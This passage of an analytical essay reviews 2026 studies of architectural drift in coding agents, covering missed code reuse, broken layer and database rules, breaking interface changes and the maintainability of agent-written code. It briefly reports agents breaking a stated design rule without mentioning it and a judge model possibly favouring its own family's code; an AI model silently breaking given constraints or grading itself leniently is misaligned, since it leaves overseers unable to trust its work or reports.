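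Ma and colleagues present this as a plain failure to reuse, and the reference solution shows that reuse was possible. But `center_within_groups` returns nested tuples of plain values, which an agent must turn back into columns before calculating with them. The task prescribed this format. The benchmark's instructions for writing tasks call for some functions whose results a test can compare as text, so some of the functions may be better suited to testing than to reuse by later programmers.

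The instructions also told agents not to modify existing files. When an existing function almost fits, a programmer would normally add an option to it, but these agents could only wrap it or write a new one. RepoReuse therefore can't show whether agents avoid editing shared code because an edit might break a test, which is where the reward view predicts the most copying.

*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from some of the researchers behind SlopCodeBench, examines awkward interfaces more directly. One agent writes a library, such as one for reading command-line options. Three other models then write programs with it, and are told to read the documentation and keep their own code thin. The benchmark compares each program's size and complexity with those of an expert's solution that uses a human-written library. A program that matches the expert's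 on every measure gets a simplicity score of 100, and one with double the expert's value on every measure gets 50.

The models averaged 61.5 for simplicity with the human-written libraries and 46.3 with no library. They passed about the same share of tests either way (85.4% and 86.4%), so the test results would not have shown whether the models used the library. With libraries written by Claude Opus 5.5, the simplicity score was slightly higher than with the human-written ones, at 64.5.

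To find out why programs were too long, the researchers examined 810 programs that failed some tests and were larger than the expert's version. They sorted them by the smallest change to the library that would have prevented the extra code. In 64% of cases, the library had the right feature, but it was too rigid to adapt or took too much code to use. In 14%, the library had nothing close to the needed feature. In at most 18%, a simpler way existed but the model didn't find it.

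This classification tends to attribute the problem to the library, because it is based on what change to the library would have helped and not on what a better programmer would have done with it. The results of a separate analysis of 180 programs are more mixed. Of 13,562 lines in which models had rebuilt functionality, 41% repeated something that the library contained but had hidden or broken. Still, neither missing context nor a habit of copying fully explains why an agent gives up on a rigid function. If agents write rigid functions that later agents avoid, part of the remedy is to get agents to write better interfaces.

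### Agents that do not look

Agents sometimes fail to see a function because they don't look for it. Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the human-written libraries with two prompts. With the short prompt, which contained only instructions to use the library and write little code, the model never opened the library in 24% of attempts and didn't see 36% of the functions and classes that the expert's solution used. The longer prompt, which included an instruction to read the documentation, reduced the unseen share to 5%.

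The library was equally available both times, so the missing 31 points were due to how the model searched. It tended to search for names it already expected to exist, much as the agent in the shop's second session searched for "currency". A better index would help such an agent only if the agent queried it. The two explanations are harder to separate than they seem because a model's training affects both how long it looks for existing code and what it does with the code it finds.

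With the long prompt, the model saw nearly everything but still didn't use it well. Its simplicity score rose from 48.7 with the short prompt to 60.4 with the long one, far below the expert's 100. These libraries are public, documented and meant for reuse, so a private helper in a large codebase should be harder to find. More capable models did better with the short prompt, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first among the eight compared.

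### Code that an agent has seen and lost

An agent may also read a function early in a session but no longer have it in its context when it writes the code. *StateTape* (2026) checked the context at 403 points where an agent was about to edit code and found that 58.5% of the code needed for the edit, measured in tokens, was absent. The agent usually had the code it was about to change, but lacked the definitions or callers one call away.

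This supports the limited-context view, but not the idea that agents need bigger context windows. The average context held only 5,900 tokens before the first edit and 28,600 after the thirtieth, a small fraction of what current models accept. Most of that content was useless for the next edit, and most of the useless part was out of date because the agent had since changed the code. The agent needs to fetch the right function again before it edits, and its context window has plenty of room for that.

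*ContextBench* (2026) found a similar loss in agents that fix bugs. Developers marked the relevant code for 1,136 tasks, and each agent had to declare which code it considered essential before submitting its fix. The drop between what the agent had inspected and what it declared ranged from 0.179 for GPT-5 to 0.435 for Devstral 2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models date from 2025, and an agent may use code that it does not declare. The result also concerns code that helps explain a bug, which an agent may not need to call.

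Agents duplicate code even when there is almost nothing to search. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that write a small script to check something, then write a nearly identical one later in the same session and leave the first on disk. It suggests that agents notice files less as the session grows. The harness also has an effect, since agents rarely wrote their own file-editing scripts when it had good editing tools. The size of the repository is unlikely to explain why an agent doesn't reuse a file it wrote earlier in the same session, though most of these scripts are disposable and do little harm to a codebase.

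### Comparisons with people and with a commercial product

RepoReuse has no human programmers to compare with, so it can't tell us whether missing a quarter to a half of the relevant library functions is unusual. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared 617 pull requests by agents and people to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used an embedding model to measure how much each new function resembled every function already in the codebase, after removing functions that the developer had only moved or renamed. A pull request's score is its highest similarity:

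score = max over new functions *f*, existing functions *g* of similarity(*f*, *g*)

Agents' pull requests had an average similarity score of 0.287, compared with 0.153 for people's, a statistically significant difference. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents often ignore chances to reuse code. Part of the gap may come from the formula. Each pull request gets the score of its most similar function, so those that add more functions will tend to score higher, even if each function is equally original. Two functions can also be similar without doing the same job, such as one that saves an order and one that saves an invoice. The study covers only one project. It also didn't record what the agents had read, so it can't show whether they failed to find existing code or found it and didn't use it.

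The most widely reported figures come from DesignVerse, a Bucharest startup that sells a product for supplying models with a client's code, architecture and standards. In November 2026, it published a report on 15 private codebases from banks, airlines, defence companies and others. *AI Coding Tools Without Company Context Cost Businesses Thousands of Engineering Hours* (2026) states that two common coding agents used the organisation's own components 55% to 59% of the time, compared with 92% for DesignVerse's product.

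Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* that each codebase is 15 to 20 years old and has more than a million lines, mostly in Ada, C++ or COBOL. An agent failed a task if it invented an interface or library, or used a public one when an internal one existed. The two agents, which DesignVerse did not name, had access to the whole repository but no custom rules or additional documents.

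The 33-point gap is weaker support for the limited-context view than it appears. Context is the product's main selling point, but DesignVerse's system also ran on its own model, and its chief executive told Constantin that the comparison was not between the same model with and without context. The model, the retrieved code and the documents all differed, so any of them could have caused the gap. A client's technical standards probably also specify which components to use, so they would give the model instructions as well as information, as the list of interfaces did in RepoReuse.

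Outsiders can't repeat the test on private codebases, and DesignVerse stands to benefit from a favorable result, but it offers a two-week evaluation that teams can run on their own code. To learn why an agent ignores internal components, a team would need to run the same model with and without the extra context and log which components the agent opened before it wrote its own.

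## Whether agents keep to layers and data models they have been given

An agent may duplicate a function because it doesn't know the function exists, but that can't explain why it departs from a design stated in its prompt. In 2026 experiments, researchers gave agents written rules for layers, databases and module boundaries, then examined the agents' code. If drift comes from limited context, agents should mostly follow these rules, but if it comes from how agents are rewarded, they should still break the rules that no test enforces.

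### The same program with more requirements

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, had agents build the server for Conduit, a site where people publish articles, comment on them and follow each other. Every task used the same specification of 19 web addresses that the server must handle, and the same 291 assertions about its responses. The tasks differed in the web framework, of which there were eight, and in up to three structural requirements:

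- four layers, each in its own directory and allowed to depend only on the layer below
- a particular database, either SQLite or PostgreSQL
- an object-relational mapping (ORM) library, which lets a program handle database rows as objects instead of writing SQL by hand

There are ten valid combinations of these requirements, from none to all three, which makes 80 tasks with the eight frameworks. The main score is the share of assertions that pass, with a zero for any program that breaks a structural requirement. These are the scores, in percent, for five of the eleven combinations of model and harness:

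| Model and harness | No requirements | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next in mini-SWE-agent | 86.4 | 66.4 | 52.6 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5-mini in OpenHands | 65.8 | 63.2 | 56.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-235B in mini-SWE-agent | 29.6 | 10.7 | 9.1 | 2.3 |

The capable combinations scored 30 points lower on average with all three requirements than with none. Even the highest-scoring combinations produced few fully correct programs. With all three requirements, MiniMax-M2.5 passed 78.6% of the assertions, but only 8.3% of its programs passed every one.

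Agents' scores in the paper fell as the number of requirements grew, not over time, and each run was a single session that started from an empty folder. The paper's title is easy to misread as a claim about forgetting. Techyon's web summary, *Constraint Decay*, can sound like forgetting too, because it says agents' adherence to their initial constraints "tends to degrade". On the separate question of forgetting, Ghimire and Damian cite a study by McMillan in which agents followed their instruction files less well as a session went on.

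Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in only one requirement to find out which requirements were responsible. Requiring layers lowered the score by 9.1 points on average, PostgreSQL by 19.3 and SQLite by 14.3. The two ORM libraries lowered it by 1.5 and 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. If the effects add up, layers, PostgreSQL and the ORM library SQLAlchemy together lower the score by 9.1 + 19.3 + 1.5 = 29.9 points, with layers accounting for less than a third of the drop.

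The database figures probably reflect extra work as much as any difficulty following rules. An agent that is free to choose can keep the articles in memory, while one that must use PostgreSQL has to design tables and write queries. MiniMax-M2.5's score rose slightly when layers were the only requirement. GPT-5.2 gained 21 points when an ORM was added to the layers and the database, perhaps because naming the library made it clearer how the code should access the data. Both models ran only four tasks at each level, so chance could explain much of these changes.

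Frameworks add requirements that prompts don't list. Across all levels, six combinations of model and harness averaged about 50% with Express, Koa and Flask, which leave most choices to the programmer. They averaged about 25% with Django and FastAPI, whose conventions a program must follow to work at all.

### Failing programs and broken rules

Most of the lost points came from programs that didn't work, rather than from working programs that broke a structural requirement. The average loss is still 28 points if programs that break a requirement keep their test scores. Among runs that had structural requirements and passed the tests, at most 0.7% broke one. The rate was higher among programs that only partly worked. With all three requirements, Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands passed 30.0% of assertions, and 2.4 of those 30 points came from programs that broke a requirement.

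Dente and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 sort two models' failed runs by cause, and its labels matched a researcher's in 49 of 50 cases. About 71% of the failures were logic errors, in which the server started but responded incorrectly. About 45% of these 157 errors were in the data layer, such as queries with a wrong filter or crashes from misusing the ORM library. A broken structural requirement caused only two of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 194 failed runs and none of MiniMax-M2.5's 28.

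A team would notice nearly all of these failures, because the tests go red. Drift is a different problem, and the experiment can't say much about it, because its structural checks are coarse. The check for layers has two parts:

1. At least three of the four layers must exist as directories.
2. No file may import from a layer above its own.

The shop's order service would pass this check after all six sessions, because it has directories for handlers, services and repositories, and none of its files imports from a higher layer. The prompt said that only services may use the data-access layer, but the check allows a handler to import from that layer directly because it is a lower one. The check for an ORM only tests whether the code mentions the library, so a program could import SQLAlchemy and still use hand-written SQL. Dente and colleagues acknowledge such gaps and point out that they can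 only hide violations, so the true decline could be larger. For the same reason, 0.7% is a lower bound on how often working programs broke the design.

Another 20 tasks started from existing code. The researchers removed a feature, such as comments, from a finished Conduit server, including the feature's handlers, queries and table definitions. They asked the agent to restore it without describing the architecture. GPT-5.2 passed every test in 50% to 55% of its runs, and the other three models did so in 13% to 48%. These results show that extending a layered codebase is hard too, but they don't measure whether the restored feature used the existing layers.

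GPT-5.2 was also three releases behind GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in SlopCodeBench. Newer models probably break fewer programs, but they may not be any better at following the rules they are given.

### One architecture in five formats

Developers can give an agent a design as prose, a diagram or code. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) changed the format of a design but kept its content constant. The program was a task manager with separate services for users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications. Each service owned its data and could not call another. Services communicated through an event bus, a module where one service posts a message and others receive it.

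Canedo wrote the design in five formats: prose, diagrams with numbered rules, an OpenAPI document (a standard way to describe web interfaces), C4 (a notation for nested components), and TypeScript interfaces with rules about imports. Six models each built the program three times from each version, for 90 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored every program from 1 to 10 on architecture, completeness, code quality and adherence to the rules, with no indication of which format the agent had received.

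| Model | Lowest average score | Highest average score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.33 (C4) | 8.50 (diagrams) | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 6.58 (OpenAPI) | 7.50 (TypeScript) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.08 (prose) | 6.92 (diagrams) | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.75 (prose) | 6.83 (C4) | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.58 (prose) | 7.25 (OpenAPI) | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.50 (TypeScript) | 6.92 (OpenAPI) | 2.42 |

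Canedo concludes that format hardly matters for the two strongest models, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, but matters a good deal for the others. The scores support this less firmly than the table suggests, because GPT-5-mini had a smaller spread than GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's spread would also fall to 1.09 without its one unusually bad result, on the TypeScript version.

Three trials per format also leave a lot of room for chance. If format had no effect and scores varied normally, the expected spread between five averages of three trials would be about

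2.33 × s / √3

where *s* is the standard deviation between trials with the same format. From the individual scores, *s* is about 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.86 for Haiku, so chance alone would produce spreads of about 1.0 and 1.2. Haiku's 1.67 is not far above that. Canedo reports no significance tests and calls the finding exploratory.

The judge, Sonnet, was also one of the models under test. GPT-5 rescored a sample of the programs, and its overall scores correlated only moderately with Sonnet's (0.47). GPT-5's scores were higher by 0.67 points for Anthropic's models, 1.00 for OpenAI's and 1.08 for Google's. Canedo sees no sign of favouritism, but these gaps are consistent with Sonnet mildly favouring code from its own family. Such a preference could raise Sonnet's average, but it would be unlikely to explain the small differences between Sonnet's formats, because it should raise the scores for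 all five.

### A rule that gets in the way

The most useful part of the experiment for drift doesn't depend on the judge. The design required that people receive a notification when somebody comments on a task assigned to them. The comment service knows which task the comment belongs to, but not who is assigned to it, and it may not ask the task service. In simplified Python (the agents wrote TypeScript), two possible solutions are:

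```python
# breaks the rule: the comment service calls the task service
def add_comment(task_id, text):
    assignee = task_service.get(task_id).assignee
    event_bus.publish("comment.added", task_id, text, assignee)

# keeps the rule: the router looks up the assignee and passes it in
def add_comment(task_id, text, assignee):
    event_bus.publish("comment.added", task_id, text, assignee)
```

Both versions notify the right person, so both would pass a behavioural test. Canedo reports that agents had trouble here with every format, and that some agents working from prose broke the rule without mentioning it.

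An automatic check of imports and similar patterns found at least one broken rule in 3 of Sonnet's 15 programs and 7 of Haiku's 15. These shares are far above the 0.7% in *Constraint Decay*, probably because this check caught calls between services on the same level and the design encouraged one such call. The format seemed to matter for Haiku. All three programs it built from prose broke a rule, with ten violations in total, while the three built from TypeScript interfaces had none. Those interfaces came with a rule naming the files that must not import each other, so the rule's exact wording may have helped more than the use of TypeScript.

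Import checks miss some violations too. In 11 of the 90 trials, the check found no violations, but Sonnet scored the program 5 or lower for obeying the rules. In some of these programs, a service received another service as an argument at creation and called it directly, so there was no import to detect.

Canedo also ran three trials in which Sonnet got the same features and web addresses but no architecture. All three programs had every required address and a working demo, but none had an event bus. They scored 5.08 on average, compared with 8.42 for programs built from prose. Part of that gap is inevitable, since the judge marked these programs against a design Sonnet had never received. Still, it shows how little of a design an agent can infer from a list of features. The automated score for the same programs was 96.8%, so a team relying on that score would hardly have noticed the missing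 event bus.

### Specifications that run

An architecture can also be a set of checks that the agent runs while it works. *CodeSpec* (2026) describes a system for adding features to existing code. The system uses the request and the repository to work out the chain of functions that a feature needs, then turns that chain into two kinds of executable specification. One tests that the parts of the chain and the connections between them are intact, and the other tests how the program behaves along the chain.

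For the shop's cancel button, the chain might run from the order page through `services/orders.py` to the repository and the `status` field. An architecture check could then fail code that skipped the service, even if it cancelled the order correctly. On FeatureBench, a benchmark of feature requests, CodeSpec did better than the coding agents it was compared with, especially on complex tasks. Canedo reports that CodeSpec's pass rate on complex tasks was 71.8%, compared with 43.8% when the specifications were plain text.

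That is a large gain in finished features, but it doesn't show that the code kept to the intended architecture. A system that derives its checks from the repository could also reproduce existing drift. For example, by session 4 the shop's repository already contained a page that queried the database directly, and a chain modelled on that page would have no service in it. Checks that block a build use rules that people have chosen, so they avoid this problem if the rules are right.

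### How well instruction files describe the code

Outside experiments, agents usually get their architecture from an instruction file. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are in the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects. They estimate that only 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' READMEs, which are for human readers. Most statements that went out of date did so within a month of being written. Developers or their agents corrected 61% of these, usually in the same commit that moved the code.

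Dependency rules were less reliable, and the 33 of 184 known to have been broken from the start are probably an undercount. The researchers reviewed 40 of the 129 rules that their program had found intact throughout, and 5 were broken. If that sample is typical, about 16 of the 129 were broken, which would raise the share of broken rules from 18% to about 27%.

Some of the broken rules describe where a project is heading. One project's rule forbids importing MUI, a user-interface library, with a note that the team is "actively removing" it. The code had 132 such imports when the rule was written and 74 at the end of the study. Another project's rule against a standard library for reading JSON had 107 violations at both points. An agent that reads only the rules can't tell that the first project is migrating and the second apparently isn't. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents follow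 the rule or the existing code in such cases, and Ghimire and Damian propose an experiment to test this.

The bigger gap may be that most files contain few rules of this kind. Only 115 of the 3,346 projects had a dependency rule that the researchers could check. The study didn't cover claims about data models.

The studies that Ghimire and Damian summarise give mixed evidence on whether instruction files help. One found that the files reduced running time and output tokens, while two others found that they raised costs and improved the share of tasks solved little or not at all. One of those two, by Gloaguen and colleagues, found that agents follow explicit instructions well but gain nothing from an overview of the repository. Zhang and colleagues found that prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code" helped most. In an experiment by Cervantes and colleagues, giving a model an architecture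 document made its code conform better to the design.

These findings can all be right, because solving a task and following a design are different outcomes. A file that prevents a layer bypass may leave the share of solved tasks unchanged, since the bypass would have passed the tests. The stronger results for explicit instructions suggest that a rule such as "only `repositories/` may query the database" helps an agent more than a paragraph describing the three layers.

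### Changes to interfaces

Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, looked for breaking changes, which can stop existing callers from working, such as removing a function or renaming a parameter. They compared pull requests by agents and people to open-source Python projects. Their program took each changed file in each commit, reconstructed the code before and after the change, and searched it for 17 known patterns. It found at least one potential breaking change in 3.45% of the agents' file changes and 7.40% of the people's. The kind of work made a big difference:

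| Kind of change | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents made breaking changes less often than people when adding features and fixing bugs, which suggests they don't alter interfaces at every opportunity. They made them more often when refactoring and doing chores, where they are more likely to be working on code that other code already depends on. The study doesn't separate breaking changes that maintainers wanted from those they didn't, and it also counts changes to functions that nothing calls.

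Human pull requests had about 36 file changes each, while agent pull requests had about five. Comparing the share of pull requests affected, 21.18% for people and 11.3% for agents, is therefore misleading. The rate per file is a fairer comparison, although a few huge pull requests could still dominate the human figures.

The method would probably miss the change to `total` in the shop's fifth session. The function kept its name and parameters and had no type annotation, so the change showed only in the value it returned.

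Agents' interfaces also seem less durable than people's. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Developers or agents later removed 7.33% of the functions and classes that agents had added, compared with 4.10% of those that people had added. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents' additions and 34 days for people's. A function removed after three days may have been a first draft that somebody improved or a duplicate that a reviewer caught, and either would be good. Removing it causes trouble only if other code has begun to call it.

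### Changes to stored data

Changes to the data model appear to be the least measured form of drift. Ferdous and colleagues looked at single pull requests, and their method wouldn't flag the shop's `is_cancelled` column even if it covered database schemas. Adding a column with a default value breaks no existing query, so it is safe by the usual definition. The shop's column caused harm because it recorded a fact that another field already stored.

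The experiments on stated designs barely test how agents handle existing data. Conduit's servers create their own tables when they start, and Canedo's task manager keeps everything in memory. Neither task required an agent to change a schema that already held customers' records or build on a field that an earlier session had added.

The closest evidence is that in 14 of the 157 logic errors Dente and colleagues classified, a change succeeded but later requests didn't reflect it. A customer who cancels an order in the shop and still finds it in her list would see the same symptom. The Conduit tests caught these errors because they send requests in a fixed order and check whether later responses reflect earlier changes. The shop's tests didn't check whether a change made on one page appeared on the other.

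## Whether lost structure makes later changes harder

The shop's second price formatter did no harm until the accountant asked for a new rounding rule. If drift usually works this way, the harm should appear when somebody next changes the code. In 2026, two groups of researchers measured this harm by having agents make the same change to human-written and agent-written code. The agents did worse on agent-written code in both studies, but differences in structure don't seem to be the main reason.

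### The same fix on human and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, took 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks. Each task has a real codebase, an issue to resolve, and tests. Their method, CodeThread, turns each task into two steps:

1. The researchers delete the bodies of a few functions (3.5 on average) but keep the names and parameters. An agent writes new bodies. The result counts only if it passes all the tests of existing behaviour and still fails the tests for the issue.
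2. The agent resolves the issue twice, once starting from its own functions and once from the original human ones.

Four models made one attempt at each version. All four had a valid first step for 406 of the tasks, and the published percentages for these convert back into the following counts:

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 | 191 | −6.2 points |
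| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 points |

The overall drop is 5.5 points. The paper's headline figure of 13.1 points is the largest drop for any model on any one benchmark. The next largest, 12.5 points for GPT-5 on FeatBench, is a difference of two tasks out of 16.

The paper's main results have no confidence intervals, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Across all the tasks, the agent succeeded on only one version in 454 pairs, and in 292 of those (64.3%) it was the human-written version. If authorship made no difference, we would expect about 227, plus or minus about 11. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the four models attempted many of the same tasks.

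Patel and colleagues looked for features that predicted which version would succeed. Branching, nesting and length in the inherited functions predicted almost nothing. The clearest predictor in the inherited code was a change in how a function checks its input or handles errors, which multiplied the odds in favour of the human version by 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). All the features together explained little of the outcome.

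In the shop, the original `price` function raises an error for an item that isn't in the table. Suppose an agent rewrites it to return 0 instead. All tests pass because none of them covers an unknown item, but a later feature that relies on the error will fail. The rewrite changes the function's behaviour but not the structure of the code.

In CodeThread, the agents filled in a few functions in files that the prompt listed, so they had little opportunity to rearrange modules or change the data model. The original code and its fixes are also public, so models that learned them in training would have an advantage on the human version.

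### Code that already fails its tests

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used slightly longer chains. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 chains of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. It starts a fresh session for each change and never sees the tests. The researchers ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models each, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

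All ten combinations solved fewer tasks on their own code, by an average of 4.0 points on the second change and 7.2 on the third. On the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so the later gaps are probably not due to chance alone.

The picture changes when we separate the pairs by whether the agent's starting code passes the tests for earlier changes. These are the differences in percentage points between agent and developer code, with 95% intervals:

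| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes, and new task not already done | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

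When the inherited code passes its tests, the disadvantage is no longer statistically detectable. Pan and colleagues conclude from the last figure in the table that any remaining disadvantage is at most half a point. That limit holds for the stricter measure, but for the new task alone the interval includes a loss of 3.8 points.

Two thirds of the agents' starting codebases failed earlier tests, and agents almost never fixed the failures. In one chain, the agent had to write a function that reads a patch from a string. The function dropped the line endings and failed the hidden tests. In the next task, the agent copied its logic into another function, which failed for the same reason. Developers who run their old tests after every change would catch most such failures, so this part of the difficulty is avoidable.

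Pan and colleagues advise teams to keep earlier tests passing rather than review agents' code for "style or structural drift". Keeping the tests passing is sound advice, but their experiment can't justify skipping the review. The median project has 1,744 lines, or about 35,000 tokens at 20 tokens a line, so an agent can read all of it. The median developer change edits 17 lines in one file. The agent also inherits at most two of its own changes, while drift builds up over many sessions. If each session of drift lowered the chance of solving the next task by 0.1 percentage points, two sessions would lower it by 0.2 points, too little for this experiment to detect, but 200 sessions would lower it by 20. In the shop example, a chain of three changes beginning with the second price formatter would end well before the new rounding rule.

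One of their examples does involve a design choice. The task was to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which lacks a function called `xrange`. The developer defined a replacement once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the lines that the task needed. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. Later commits from the project's history then added code that used `xrange`, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. The comparison slightly favors the developer's version, because the later code was written for a module in which `xrange` existed. The example still resembles drift, because the agent handled in several places what the developer handled in one, and the failures appeared two changes later.

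SWE-Maintain seems to contradict CodeThread, where agents did 5.5 points worse even though the inherited code had to pass the existing tests. Task size may explain part of the difference. Of CodeThread's net loss of 89 solved tasks, 70 came from SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of longer edits across several files in professional codebases. The models also differed, and one of CodeThread's four, GPT-5, showed no overall loss.

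Neither benchmark measures how hard the code is for people to maintain. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended the resulting code without AI. The researchers found no significant difference between those who extended AI-assisted code and those who extended the rest, either in how long they took or in the quality of their code. However, the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and the code contained only one AI-assisted feature.

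### Development speed after adopting Cursor

Harm from structural problems has more time to appear in real projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. It used difference-in-differences, the method Larsen and Moghaddam later applied to architectural smells.

Projects sped up for about two months after adopting Cursor. In the first month they made 55% more commits than expected and added three to five times as many lines. The increase in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and after that there was no significant gain in either measure.

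Meanwhile, static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. (The paper's discussion gives 25% for complexity, which doesn't match its results table.) Part of the increase comes from having more code. In a second model that accounts for codebase size, Cursor projects had only 9% more complexity and no significant increase in warnings.

He and colleagues do link complexity to slower development. They estimate how the number of lines a project adds in one month depends on its complexity the month before. With both on a logarithmic scale, the coefficient is −0.718. If complexity doubles, the number of added lines is therefore multiplied by

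2^(−0.718) ≈ 0.61

which is a fall of 39%. The paper gives 64.5%, but this appears to be a slip, since it equals 2^0.718 − 1. For the 41% rise in complexity that the researchers found, the factor is

1.41^(−0.718) ≈ 0.78

or a fall of 22%. In the same model, adopting Cursor raises the number of added lines by 184%, so complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain.

He and his colleagues also doubt that complexity alone ended the speed-up. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less. They still found a speed-up in months when developers were editing Cursor's configuration files, which suggests that those developers were still using it.

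Even the 22% isn't an estimate of how much architectural drift slows development. The complexity measure counts branching and nesting, while Larsen and Moghaddam found no clear change in the number of architectural smells when projects adopted agents. Complexity also tends to rise alongside other things that slow a project, such as harder features or fading interest, and the model can only partly separate their effects. Added lines are also a doubtful measure of speed, because a team that merges two price formatters has done useful work but may have added almost no code.

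*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), a follow-up to the Cursor study, found meaningful speed gains from autonomous agents only in projects that hadn't used AI tools before. Warnings and complexity rose in projects with and without earlier AI use, by about 18% and 39% according to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026). Projects that had already used AI tools therefore became more complex and gained little speed, but that doesn't show that the complexity limited their speed gains.

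### Two codebases with equal behaviour

To isolate the effect of structure, researchers would have to give agents the same tasks in two codebases that behave alike and differ only in structure. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) comes closest to this. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the code analyzer they used to measure cleanliness, so the company benefits if clean code turns out to matter.

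Researchers built six pairs of codebases, each with one cleaner and one messier version. In three pairs, agents degraded a clean codebase by copying helper functions into their callers, duplicating logic, adding dead code and occasionally merging modules. In the other three, agents cleaned up a messy one. The researchers used tests to check that both versions in a pair behaved the same. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 runs.

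The agents passed about the same share of the hidden tests on the cleaner code (91.3%) as on the messier code (92.1%). On the cleaner code, they used 7.1% fewer input tokens and returned 34% less often to files they had already edited. For tasks that spanned several modules, they used 10.7% fewer input tokens on the cleaner code. For tasks inside a single complicated region, token use was about the same on both.

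The saving in tokens is uncertain. Excluding six simple control tasks, the agent used fewer tokens with the cleaner code on 16 tasks and more on 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The individual results show that the kind of clean-up matters. In one codebase, the clean-up had replaced two methods of several hundred lines with short ones that call named helpers. The agent could find the right helper with a text search, and used 35% fewer tokens on one task. In another codebase, the clean-up had added helpers around the main logic without simplifying it, and the agent used 8% more tokens on one task.

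If tokens were the only cost of messy code, cleaning it up would rarely pay for itself. A 7.1% saving on a task with $18 of input is about $1.28, so a $15,000 rewrite would break even after roughly 11,700 such tasks. This supports the view that structure matters less when agents maintain the code, at least for the kind of mess in this experiment.

Messy code may also make mistakes more likely. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) found that language models refactoring a file broke its behaviour less often if the file had a higher CodeHealth score, which the company CodeScene calculates from code smells. But the paper compared different files, and a file that does something difficult may both score lower and be easier to break.

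Trivedi and Schmitt matched the two versions on architecture, so apart from the occasional merged module, their experiment doesn't test the effect of layers or data models. Nobody seems to have published one that does. Such an experiment could start from two copies of the shop's order service. One would follow the design, and the other would have the second price formatter, the direct query in the customer page and the merged modules. The second copy would have to leave out the duplicate `is_cancelled` field because it changes what customers see.

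Agents would then get the same requests in both copies, such as changing the rounding rule, moving the orders to another database or replacing the invoicing code with a bought product. The hidden tests would have to compare the web page with the invoice, or they would miss the mistake that the second formatter makes likely. To find out whether changes become harder as drift accumulates, the researchers could repeat the experiment with copies that had drifted for 10, 50 and 200 sessions. The choice of requests would strongly affect the result. Rewording a page probably takes the same effort in both copies, so researchers would also need to know how often real teams ask for changes that involve the damaged structure.

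## Whether automatic checks and regular clean-up can hold an architecture in place

A team that wants to keep its architecture can use conformance checks to reject changes that break the design, or it can accept those changes and repair the code later. Repairs used to depend on programmers finding the time, but some teams now have agents make them on a schedule.

### From a written rule to a failed build

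A conformance check starts from a rule in ordinary language, such as "only repositories may access the database". Somebody then has to restate it in terms of things a program can find in source code, such as folders and imports. ArchUnit, a tool for Java, lets developers write such rules as tests. Here is a similar rule for the shop, assuming that every file with a query imports a module called `database`:

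```python
import ast
from pathlib import Path

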